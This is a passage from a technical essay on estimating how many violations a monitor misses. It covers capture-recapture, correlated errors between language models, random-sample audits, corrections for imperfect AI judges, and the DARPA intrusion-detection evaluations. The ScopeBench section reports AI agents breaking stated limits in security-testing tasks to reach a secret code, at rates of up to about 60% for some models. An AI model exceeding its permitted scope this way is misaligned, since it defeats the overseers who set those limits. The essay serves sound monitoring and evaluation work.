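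Briand and colleagues tried to correct for consistently low estimates by multiplying them by a factor from past inspections, but this did not work for teams of two or three. The typical error across all documents moved close to zero, but the corrected estimates for individual documents were often still much too low or had become much too high. For teams of two, the correction also tripled the variance of the Lincoln-Petersen-type estimates. The factor was unreliable because the amount of dependence differed from one document to the next. A company that calculated *d* from last year's violations would have the same problem if the mix of easy and hard violations had since changed.

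El Emam and Laitenberger got more favourable results for teams of two in a simulation. They found that an estimate allowing for inspectors of different ability works well when its assumptions hold, and that using it to decide whether to repeat an inspection is better than never repeating one. This is compatible with the NASA results, because a simulation can be designed to satisfy the assumptions and NASA's documents may not have satisfied them.

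Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, reviewed this work and found that most of it was evaluations, most of which recommended the jackknife. Experience from people who had used the method in practice was still lacking.

### Phishing sites, and what to count

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords. It compared two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days. Phishers vary web addresses to get past filters, so the two reports could list the same fraud under different addresses. The paper therefore grouped similar sites into scams and counted those instead of web addresses. It also counted *netblocks*, here groups of 256 neighbouring internet addresses.

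The reports captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the netblocks, because a netblock counts as found if the reports contain any phishing site in it. If criminals run ten scams from one netblock and the reports list one of them, coverage is 10% of scams and 100% of netblocks. An internet provider that blocks whole netblocks would care about the 80%, and a bank trying to warn its customers about each scam would care about the 40%. The choice of unit also matters when monitoring AI agents. A monitor that flags one of ten harmful actions in each session has caught 100% of the sessions but 10% of the actions.

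Unlike the NASA documents, the phishing data had no known total to check the estimates against. *Fishing for phishes* notes that each report may favour certain kinds of site. If both favoured the same kinds, even the 40% would be too high.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped that systems built by different people would make different mistakes, and *N-version programming* relies on this. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If failures are independent, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will both fail on the same case once in a million.

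Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

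Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. Based on the statistics Knight and Leveson report, there would have been about 126 such cases, a tenth as many, if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

In one pair, a version from the University of California failed 97 times, and a version from the University of Virginia failed in 94 of those cases. The Virginia version failed in only 0.23% of all cases, so if their failures had been independent, the two would most likely never have failed together.

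About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. In one example, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line from the angle between them. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer, working independently, forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

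Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was fairly modest. They said that the result might not apply to other programs, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but by less than independent failures would imply.

In capture-recapture, the violations that both detectors miss matter most. In the estimate for the company's monitor, there are 40. If there were actually 400 because the same violations are hard for both detectors to catch, the total would be 860 and the monitor's recall would be 47%.

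### Two language models as the two lists

Language models have made N-version programming much cheaper by writing the programs, and people are experimenting with it again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Asking two language models to look for violations in the same transcripts is equally cheap. Whether the overlap in what they find is informative depends on how often they are wrong about the same cases.

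In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
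| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more on Helm and seven more on HuggingFace. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers know of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A company that picks the two best models on the market as its two detectors may therefore get a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes.

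These percentages show which wrong answer the models give when both are wrong, so they are not estimates of *d*. A detector that only decides "violation" or "no violation" can give only one wrong answer in each case. Capture-recapture depends on whether the models are wrong about the same cases.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers more direct evidence. When models failed a question in this legal test, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right on 99.6% of questions, and all 15 would almost never be wrong on the same one. In the test, all 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, which are equivalent to violations that every detector misses.

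Legal questions are not agent transcripts, and two monitors might be less alike than these models. But the danger is greatest when the detectors are most similar. Suppose the company's second detector is the same model as the monitor with a slightly different prompt. It finds 380 violations, 370 of which the monitor also found. The estimated total is 411 and the monitor's recall appears to be 97%. If the second detector were an exact copy, both lists would contain the same 400 violations, and the estimate would be

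$$\frac{400 \times 400}{400} = 400$$

Recall would be 100% no matter how many violations the model missed, because the denominator would again contain only what the monitor found.

A better second list would come from evidence other than transcripts. Customer complaints, or a record of which files an agent deleted, may reveal violations that look harmless in a transcript. This reduces the dependence between the lists but may not remove it, because violations that are obvious in a transcript may also be the ones customers notice.

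### Making one list a random sample

Dependence is also why Agarwal and colleagues at Meta, who derived bounds from user reports, reject estimating wrongful removals from the overlap between audits and appeals. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be recognised in the audit and to prompt an appeal. The two lists would therefore share more errors than independent lists would, and the estimated total would be too low. The chance of finding an error also varies sharply from case to case. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the estimate is "unstable to the point of uselessness".

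This objection is strong when both lists favour easy cases. It is weaker if the audit draws its cases at random, because an obvious error is then as likely to enter the audit as a subtle one. Dependence can still arise if the auditors recognise obvious errors more reliably, but it would then come from their judgement rather than from how the cases were selected.

Doerfler and colleagues use this in their *anchor-stream design*. The first list can be any list, however unrepresentative, as long as the second, the anchor stream, is a simple random sample of the whole population, drawn without regard to the first. The detector cannot affect which violations enter the sample, so the design makes the two lists independent. In their example, the first list is hospital reports of recurrent breast cancer, and the anchor stream comes from specialists' review of the medical records of 200 randomly selected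 patients.

The Lincoln-Petersen formula is valid with such a sample, but Doerfler and colleagues use a more precise one. Let *L* be the number of violations on the detector's list and *y* the number of new violations in the sample, meaning those not on that list. Then

$$\hat{N} = L + y \times \frac{\text{all cases not on the list}}{\text{sampled cases not on the list}}$$

The detector's catches are already known, so the formula counts them exactly and uses the sample only to estimate what is missing.

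Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions with 800 violations, and its monitor caught 400. Reviewers read a random 1,000 sessions and find 80 violations, 40 of them on the monitor's list. Both formulas give 800:

$$\frac{400 \times 80}{40} = 800 \qquad\qquad 400 + 40 \times \frac{9{,}600}{960} = 800$$

The 95% interval is about 630 to 950 violations with Chapman's version and 685 to 915 with the newer formula. The second interval puts recall between 44% and 58%. If the company had instead compared its monitor with a second detector that missed the same kinds of violations, it might have reported 80% recall.

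#### The cost when violations are rare

In that example, 8% of the sessions were violations. If the same 800 violations are spread over a million sessions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain 0.8 of them on average, and 45% of such samples will contain none. To find about 80, reviewers would have to read 100,000 sessions, which would take around 8,300 hours at five minutes each.

With smaller samples, the estimates depend on very few violations. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the million sessions and find two violations, one of which the monitor had caught. Lincoln-Petersen gives a total of 800, Chapman's version gives about 600, and the formula from Doerfler and colleagues gives 733. In 30% of such samples, reviewers would find none of the monitor's 400 catches, and Lincoln-Petersen would require dividing by zero. The formula from Doerfler and colleagues still gives an estimate, which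 is again 733 if reviewers find one violation the monitor missed.

The company would get the same total by sampling only the unflagged sessions and finding one miss in 3,000. The anchor-stream design removes the dependence by turning capture-recapture into random sampling, so it also has the drawbacks of random sampling.

The design also relies on Doerfler and colleagues' assumption that nobody records a case wrongly. If reviewers overlook the same subtle violations as the monitor, those violations are missing from both lists even though the sessions were chosen at random.

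### Few uses on AI failures

Few published studies appear to use capture-recapture to count the failures of AI systems. The closely related *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI image detector to check whether French records of rooftop solar panels were complete. In that study, the AI detector is one of the instruments, and the failures are gaps in the official records.

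The detector found 589,623 installations in aerial photographs. To measure its precision, the researchers checked some of these by hand. To measure its recall, they took installations they had identified without the detector and calculated the fraction it had found, which is the *m*/*n*₂ of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated there were 822,981 installations. The installations' total generating capacity was within 3.3% of the national grid operator's figure.

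The agreement was much worse in southern Corsica, where the operator's records covered only 39% of the estimated capacity. A monitor could likewise have reasonable estimated recall overall but miss most violations in one product or language, so a company would need to estimate recall separately for each.

The detector's recall also depended on where Kasmi and colleagues measured it. It was 84% for the image model itself but 61% after all the later processing steps. Using the 84% would have lowered their estimate by more than 200,000 installations, to roughly 600,000.

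## When the judge of the truth is also wrong

Random sampling, red teams and capture-recapture all need an oracle to decide which cases are violations. Human reviewers, laboratory tests and AI judges (language models that read a transcript and rule on it) all make mistakes, so an oracle has its own recall and specificity. Until now, we have mostly assumed that the reviewers at the company with a million sessions are always right. Using the medical term *sensitivity* for the oracle's recall helps distinguish it from the detector's.

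### How wrong labels change recall

Suppose the monitor caught 400 of 800 violations and raised 100 false alarms, so its true recall is 50%. The table shows what the company would report if reviewers read all one million sessions but made one kind of mistake.

| How the reviewers err | Catches recorded | Misses recorded | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlook one violation in five, at random | 320 | 320 | 50% |
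| They wrongly condemn one innocent session in 1,000, at random | 400 | 1,399 | 22% |
| They recognise every violation the monitor caught, but only a quarter of those it missed | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| They see the monitor's verdicts and always agree | 500 | 0 | 100% |

If reviewers overlook harmful sessions at random, the monitor's measured catch rate doesn't change, because they remove the same share of its catches and its misses. Randomly judging innocent sessions to be harmful greatly lowers the measured rate, because nearly all innocent sessions are unflagged and each unflagged session that a reviewer judges harmful counts as a miss. Reviewers who share the monitor's blind spots or copy its answers make it look better than it is.

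*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes the same pattern in medicine. If a test and the reference standard it is judged against err independently, the test looks less accurate than it is. More often they err on the same cases, because mild cases are hard for both to detect. The test then usually looks more accurate than it is.

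One of their examples is whooping cough. Researchers examined 212 patients with severe coughing fits, using a bacterial culture, a genetic test (PCR) and a blood test, and concluded that 27 had the disease. The culture, which was the traditional oracle, found only eight of them. PCR found ten of the 27, a recall of 37%. But it found five of the culture's eight, so anyone who trusted the culture would have put its recall at 62.5%. Had PCR missed cases independently of the culture, it would have found about three of the eight. (The 27 may leave out patients whom all three tests missed, in which case even 37% is too high.)

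Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two detectors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference standard strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the standard's and the other's did not. A company would create this situation if it compared monitors from two AI developers using a judge built on one developer's model, because language models often make the same mistakes.

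#### Labels made with sight of the answer

The last row of the table is an extreme case of *incorporation bias*, which arises when the detector's output helps determine the label. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) investigated why so many medical tests that were introduced with optimism had later proved worthless. One of the two main problems they found was that researchers had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis.

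Kohn and colleagues give clear examples of this circularity. One study reported how well the blood protein troponin T predicted major cardiac events, which included heart attacks defined by raised troponin T. In another, two cardiologists looked at patients' chest X-rays before deciding who had heart failure, and the study then found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment similarly used the field sobriety test both as a test under evaluation and as the standard for impairment.

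Hiding the detector's output from the people who write the labels removes this bias and takes little effort. Mohl and colleagues' graders could see the AI scanners' explanations, so it could have affected their labels. However, hiding the output does not fix shared blind spots.

A study biased in a test's favor can still show that the test is inadequate. Neurosurgeons used X-rays to help decide whether a patient's brain shunt (a drainage tube) had failed, and a study then used their diagnoses to evaluate the X-rays. This should have made the X-rays look more sensitive than they were, yet their measured sensitivity was inadequate. Kohn and colleagues conclude that a normal X-ray can't rule out a failed shunt.

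### Correcting a judged rate

If the judge's error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them. Let *π* be the true share of violations and *q* the share of cases that the judge calls violations. The judge's positives consist of the violations it recognises and the innocent cases it condemns:

$$q = Se \times \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for *π* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which its two authors published in 1978:

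$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose an AI judge calls 6% of sessions violations and its sensitivity is 80%.

| Judge's specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 6.3% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 94% | 0% |

At a specificity of 94%, false alarms alone would account for the whole measured rate of 6%. Changing the sensitivity has a much smaller effect. With specificity at 99%, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% lowers the corrected rate from 7.2% to 5.6%.

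Specificity matters so much because violations are rare. If 39 of 1,000 sessions contain violations, a judge with a specificity of 97% wrongly flags 29 of the 961 innocent sessions. It correctly flags 31 of the violations, so nearly half of its 60 positives are wrong.

The specificity therefore has to be known very precisely. If the judge condemns none of 100 innocent sessions, the rule of three implies only that its specificity is probably above 97%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to 7.5%. The company's violations are far rarer, at 0.08% of sessions. A judge with 99.9% specificity would condemn about 1,000 innocent sessions there, more than there are real violations. Showing that specificity is at least 99.99% would require the judge to clear 30,000 innocent sessions without a mistake.

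It usually takes less work to have people reread every session the judge labels a violation. If the judge mislabels 1% of innocent sessions and people wrongly confirm one in 100 of those, only one innocent session in 10,000 ends up with the wrong label. To estimate missed violations, the company would apply the correction only to unflagged sessions, using error rates measured on unflagged sessions.

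The correction fails completely when *Se* + *Sp* = 1. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, such a judge is equally likely to label a case positive whether the case is truly positive or negative, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

### Honest intervals for AI judges

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judge saw only some of the cases, and people measured its error rates on a limited set of labelled examples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that covers both. Leaving out adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

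$$\frac{1}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of cases the judge reviewed, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of innocent cases and violations that people labelled to calibrate it. Running the judge on more sessions shrinks only the first term. When *π* is small, the sensitivity term almost disappears and the specificity term keeps nearly its full weight.

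If the judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity is run on a very large number of sessions and calibrated on 100 violations and 100 innocent cases, the corrected rate is 3.9%, with a 95% interval from zero to about 8%. Labelling another 900 innocent cases would narrow the interval to about 2.5–5.3%, while another 900 violations would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues derive how best to divide the labelling, which in this example is roughly six innocent cases for every violation.

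In simulations with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, an ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the method's interval contained it about 95% of the time.

They also asked whether the AI judge was worth using, since the people who calibrate it could label a random sample of the test cases instead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two AI answers, none of seven AI judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The judge in the 6% example doesn't meet their criterion, because its corrected rate would have about 50% more variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels.

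Another method, PPI++, starts from the violation rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on all the cases. The worse the judge is, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate almost unchanged.

#### When the error rates don't carry over

The Rogan-Gladen correction works even if violations are more common in the labelled examples than in the traffic. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, and they may differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when an analyst measures a judge's error rates once and uses them for two different models.

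Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Measured against those answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The AI judge, Mistral Large, was poor at grading Qwen's answers (*Se* + *Sp* − 1 = 0.38) and barely better than chance at grading Gemma's (0.09).

| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
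| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer worse. Only PPI++ put Gemma clearly ahead, and it overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim if the rates are high or differ between models. But this check isn't sufficient. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

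### ScopeBench

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) combines exact proof with an AI judge. It gives eight models 30 security-testing tasks and tells them which systems or actions are off limits. Each task asks the agent to submit a secret code that it can reach only by breaking those limits, so success proves a violation, as in ImpossibleBench. An agent can also break the limits without submitting anything, and for those runs a judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the transcript. The judge isn't told which model produced the transcript, and it must cite the action that broke the rule.

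Out of 1,440 runs with limits, 227 were proven violations. The judge found 331 more among the other 1,213, for a total of 558, or 39%. (Like the ImpossibleBench rates, this figure can't be applied to ordinary work.)

To check the judge, an expert who did not see its verdicts labelled 100 of the runs without a submitted code. The judge had found violations in 50 of these runs and cleared the other 50. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 violation verdicts and found no violations in the cleared runs. After weighting for the uneven sample, Caldwell and colleagues estimated the judge's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 90.5%.

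The 100% sensitivity is less certain than "36 out of 36" suggests. All 36 violations came from the condemned half, so the only evidence that the judge misses nothing is that the 50 sampled cleared runs contained no violations. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the 882 cleared runs, or about 53, could still be violations. The judge would then have recognised about 238 (72% of 331) of 291 violations, a sensitivity of 82%.

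Caldwell and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the runs without a submitted code and add the proven violations back. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Proven violations | Proven plus judged | Corrected total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% (47–76%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% (9–37%) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.4% | 24.4% | 16.5% (4–30%) |
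| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% (1–13%) |

False positives could account for all of Trinity's judged violations. The judge flagged 16 of Trinity's 172 runs without a submitted code, and a judge with 90.5% specificity would be expected to flag about 16 even if none of the 172 contained a violation. But the same audit found that 72% of the judge's flags were correct, and at that rate about 12 of the 16 would be real. The first calculation assumes that the judge's specificity is the same for Trinity as for the other models, while the second assumes that its precision is the same. The first assumption is safer because precision falls when violations are rarer, but nobody measured the judge's specificity for Trinity separately. Reading the 16 transcripts would show how many of the violations are real.

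Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat the corrected values as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the results depend on the judge's errors. Their main results are the number of proven violations, which is a minimum, and the uncorrected total. They warn that the judge's errors may vary with the model, the type of task or the length of the transcript, and that a single expert may share a bias with the design of the tasks. This caution seems right, since applying one set of error rates to eight models repeats the practice that made the biology comparison misleading. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is large under every version of the count, so it doesn't depend on the correction.

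### Estimating accuracy without a trusted judge

Sometimes no oracle is good enough to calibrate anything. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that, under certain conditions, we can use the results of two imperfect tests together to estimate the error rates of both. The method is called a *latent class model* because nobody directly observes which class each case belongs to, such as sick or healthy.

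If everyone in one population takes both tests, there are four possible pairs of results. Their shares add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity), so there are infinitely many solutions. A second population supplies three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are enough numbers to solve for all six unknowns.

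This works only if prevalence differs between the populations, the tests have the same error rates in both, and the tests err independently of each other among the sick and among the healthy. The difference in prevalence separates false alarms from misses, because disagreements between the tests are mostly false alarms where almost everyone is healthy and mostly misses where most people are sick. Swapping the labels "sick" and "healthy" fits the data equally well, so the analyst also assumes that the tests are better than chance.

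Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 72% in the second, and miss rates at 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. These figures are close to the estimates, but they don't check the false-alarm rates. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests are a doubtful case by that standard.

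Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different tests often measure the same substance. Suppose three detectors examine 10,000 sessions. Each flags 800, and the overlaps are exactly what three independent detectors with 80% recall would produce from 1,000 violations. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly.

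| Explanation | Violations | Each detector's recall | Each detector's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detectors err independently | 1,000 | 80% | 100% |
| There are 600 more violations that none of them can recognise | 1,600 | 50% | 100% |
| Of the 1,000 apparent violations, 400 are innocent sessions that fool all three equally often | 600 | 80% | 60% |

More sessions of the same kind would not show which explanation is true. Models can include terms for dependence, but Albert and Dodd (2004) warned in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that the choice of terms affects the estimated accuracy. The National Institutes of Health's summary of their work, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, adds that the competing models are nearly impossible to tell apart. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the estimated recall is right. *Latent Class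 Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the models are typically hard to distinguish with ten or fewer tests, and few studies could run more than that.

Albert and Dodd also found that if a trusted oracle examines even a small percentage of the cases, the estimates no longer depend much on the assumed form of dependence. In the example, an exact check of 100 random unflagged sessions would find about seven violations if the detectors were missing 600, and usually none if they were independent. A check of 20 random flagged sessions would find about eight innocent ones if the detectors were being fooled. These 120 checks, out of 10,000 sessions, would almost certainly identify the right explanation.

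### Does every judge need another judge?

The remedy assumes a trusted oracle. An AI judge checks the monitor and people check the AI judge, but people also make mistakes. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human labels as the truth. All five annotators agreed on only 68 of the 100 transcripts that Caldwell and colleagues used to develop their judge. Adding annotators helps, but *As if sand were stone*, a study of medical labels, calculates that it takes ten raters who are each right 81% of the time to produce labels that are 95% accurate, and calls that estimate optimistic.

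One reply is that the last judge only has to be good enough that its errors would not change the decision. For example, people might have measured the specificity of the AI judge with a corrected rate of 3.9% on 1,000 sessions they believed to be innocent. If ten of those were really violations, the judge would have correctly flagged about eight of them, and the people would have counted these as false alarms. The measured specificity would be 96.2% instead of 97%, and the corrected rate would be 2.9% instead of 3.9%, a considerable error from 1% of bad labels. But a company that has decided to withdraw its agent if more than 2% of sessions break the rule would withdraw it either way, so it doesn't need another layer of judges.

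Exact checks are more reliable than an AI judge because they don't need another judge to verify them. In 46 of the ScopeBench runs that the AI judge marked as violations, the secret code appears in the agent's records although the agent never submitted it. A program can establish this by comparing two strings of text. The AI judge had also found the hidden violation in every run where this check could prove one.

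This is good evidence about a limited group of cases. The 46 agents had reached the code, which may make their violations the easiest to recognise. The judge flagged another 285 runs in which no code appears, and the exact check can't confirm any of those. The check also tests only the judge's sensitivity. A missing code doesn't prove that the agent obeyed the rule, so the check could not reveal false alarms, which were the only errors the expert found and the ones that matter most when violations are rare. Showing that an agent obeyed the rule requires a complete record, such as a log of every connection it made. If the company has such a log for every session and the rule concerns only connections, it can search the log instead of using the judge.

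For the remaining cases, the company has to rely on judges whose errors are unlikely to coincide with the monitor's. It can hide the monitor's verdicts from them, choose cases at random and give them different evidence, such as the state of the files after a session instead of the agent's account of it. The company has to base its case for the judges' independence on how they work, because agreement between them would not prove it, as the three explanations above show.

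Some disagreements are not errors. On the 100 transcripts with five annotators, the AI judge's specificity was only 65%, but eight of its nine false alarms were on transcripts that one or two annotators had also labelled as violations. Where all five annotators found no violation, the judge agreed on ten of 11 transcripts. The disputed transcripts may have no correct label until someone makes the rule more precise, and a sixth annotator would only add another vote. The company can report two results, one counting the disputed sessions as violations and the other counting them as non-violations.

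## What the testing of intrusion detectors showed

An *intrusion detector* is a program that monitors network traffic, or the activity logs of a single computer, and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. *Signature* detectors look for traces of known attacks. *Anomaly* detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Researchers have tested both kinds on scheduled attacks since the 1990s. Much of the test data is public, which has allowed others to find flaws in the tests.

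As with any detector, alarms on a live network can be used to measure precision but not recall, because an intruder who sets off no alarm gives the analyst nothing to investigate. The share of records without alarms that are innocent is also poor evidence of how well a detector works. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small network whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. By his formula, a record that raises no alarm has about a 99.998% probability of being innocent even if the detector never raises an alarm.

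### Scheduled attacks on a simulated base

In 1998 the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors that the agency had funded. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory first considered attacking a real network and recording the result, but this would have exposed private data and might have damaged the machines. Removing the private data from recorded traffic would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web page. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base, where a few computers generated the traffic of hundreds of users on thousands of machines. Scripts sent email, browsed copies of real websites and edited documents on behalf of imaginary secretaries and programmers.

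The laboratory ran scripted attacks against this network and logged when each one took place. Developers received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks marked, to adjust their detectors, and then two weeks without marks. They sent back lists of suspected attacks, which the laboratory compared with its log. The unmarked weeks contained 120 attacks, so the denominator was 120 no matter what the detectors found.

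At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of old attacks (those whose type had appeared in the training data), depending on the category. They caught less than 25% of new attacks in two of the four categories, which were attacks that disable a service and attacks that give an outsider access to a machine. In the other two categories, they caught new attacks about as often as old ones, because the new ones worked in much the same way.

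*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports on a second round with 18 systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* notes that two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, which gave the anomaly detectors clean examples of normal traffic. The best systems detected an average of 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones, again at ten false alarms a day. All 18 systems missed every instance of ten of the 58 attack types. An attack total compiled from the systems' own alarms, even by pooling all 18 lists, would have omitted those ten types.

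The developers still had some influence over the denominator in 1999. Each group described in advance which attacks its system was designed to detect, and the laboratory scored the system only on those. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) counts 201 attacks in the test, so for four of the systems the detection rate can be calculated over all attacks as well as over those the system was designed to detect.

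| System | Attacks caught | Attacks it was designed for | Share of those | Share of all 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 15 | 27 | 56% | 7% |
| Expert-1 | 85 | 169 | 50% | 42% |
| Expert-2 | 81 | 173 | 47% | 40% |
| Data mining | 41 | 102 | 40% | 20% |

The forensics system, which examined the files of one type of computer each night, ranks first by the share of attacks detected within its scope and last by the share of all attacks detected. Scoring it on the 27 attacks in its scope was fair, because its developers had named that scope before the test and could not drop an attack after missing it. But someone choosing a single system to protect a whole network would need the share of all attacks, shown in the last column.

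### McHugh's critique

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed the published record of both evaluations and argued that the laboratory had not shown that its results would hold on real networks. In his view, the crucial failure concerned the background traffic. False alarms come entirely from innocent traffic, so a false-alarm rate measured on simulated traffic is informative only if detectors react to it much as they would to real traffic. He found no sign that anyone had checked this, or that the simulation included the malformed packets (packets are the small units in which networks carry data) and sudden floods caused by faulty software that occur in real traffic.

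The simulated base also had very little traffic, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four training days that McHugh examined. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised ten a day on the simulated base would raise 100 or more in that building.

McHugh objected that the mix of attacks was unrealistic. The laboratory ran similar numbers from each category, but on real networks the most common by far are *probes*, which scan machines for weaknesses. The mix affects any overall detection rate. Suppose a detector roughly matched the best result that any system achieved in each category in 1998, catching 97% of probes, 70% of attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights, 65% of attacks that disable a service, and 35% of break-ins by outsiders. On the mix in the test, it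 would catch 66% of all attacks. If nine in ten attacks were probes and the rest were split equally among the other three categories, it would catch 93%.

The 1998 test also concentrated its attacks on a few machines. One computer was the target of 45 attacks and another of 28, while most of the simulated machines faced nothing worse than a scan. A developer who noticed this pattern in the training data could have set the detector to watch only the few real targets, which would have reduced its false alarms. McHugh doesn't accuse anyone of doing this, but points out that it would have been easy and within the letter of the rules.

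What counted as an attack was also unclear. Many security teams deliberately ignore short scans because they are common and rarely lead to anything, but the 1998 test counted some as attacks. A detector configured to ignore them would have lost points for doing what its owner wanted. The laboratory added a written security policy in 1999, but McHugh thought it was so permissive that it might have allowed some actions scored as attacks.

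### The unit of analysis

DARPA had set a goal of a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and McHugh asked what it was 0.1% *of*. A false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of innocent cases, so calculating it requires defining a case. One detector might classify each packet as hostile or innocent, while another might classify a whole session between two computers after it has finished.

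Suppose a network has 66,000 innocent sessions a day, about as many as in the 1998 test, with an average of 50 packets each. Three detectors each raise 66 false alarms a day.

| How the detector works | Decisions about innocent traffic | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session | 66,000 | 0.1% |
| Judges each packet | 3,300,000 | 0.002% |
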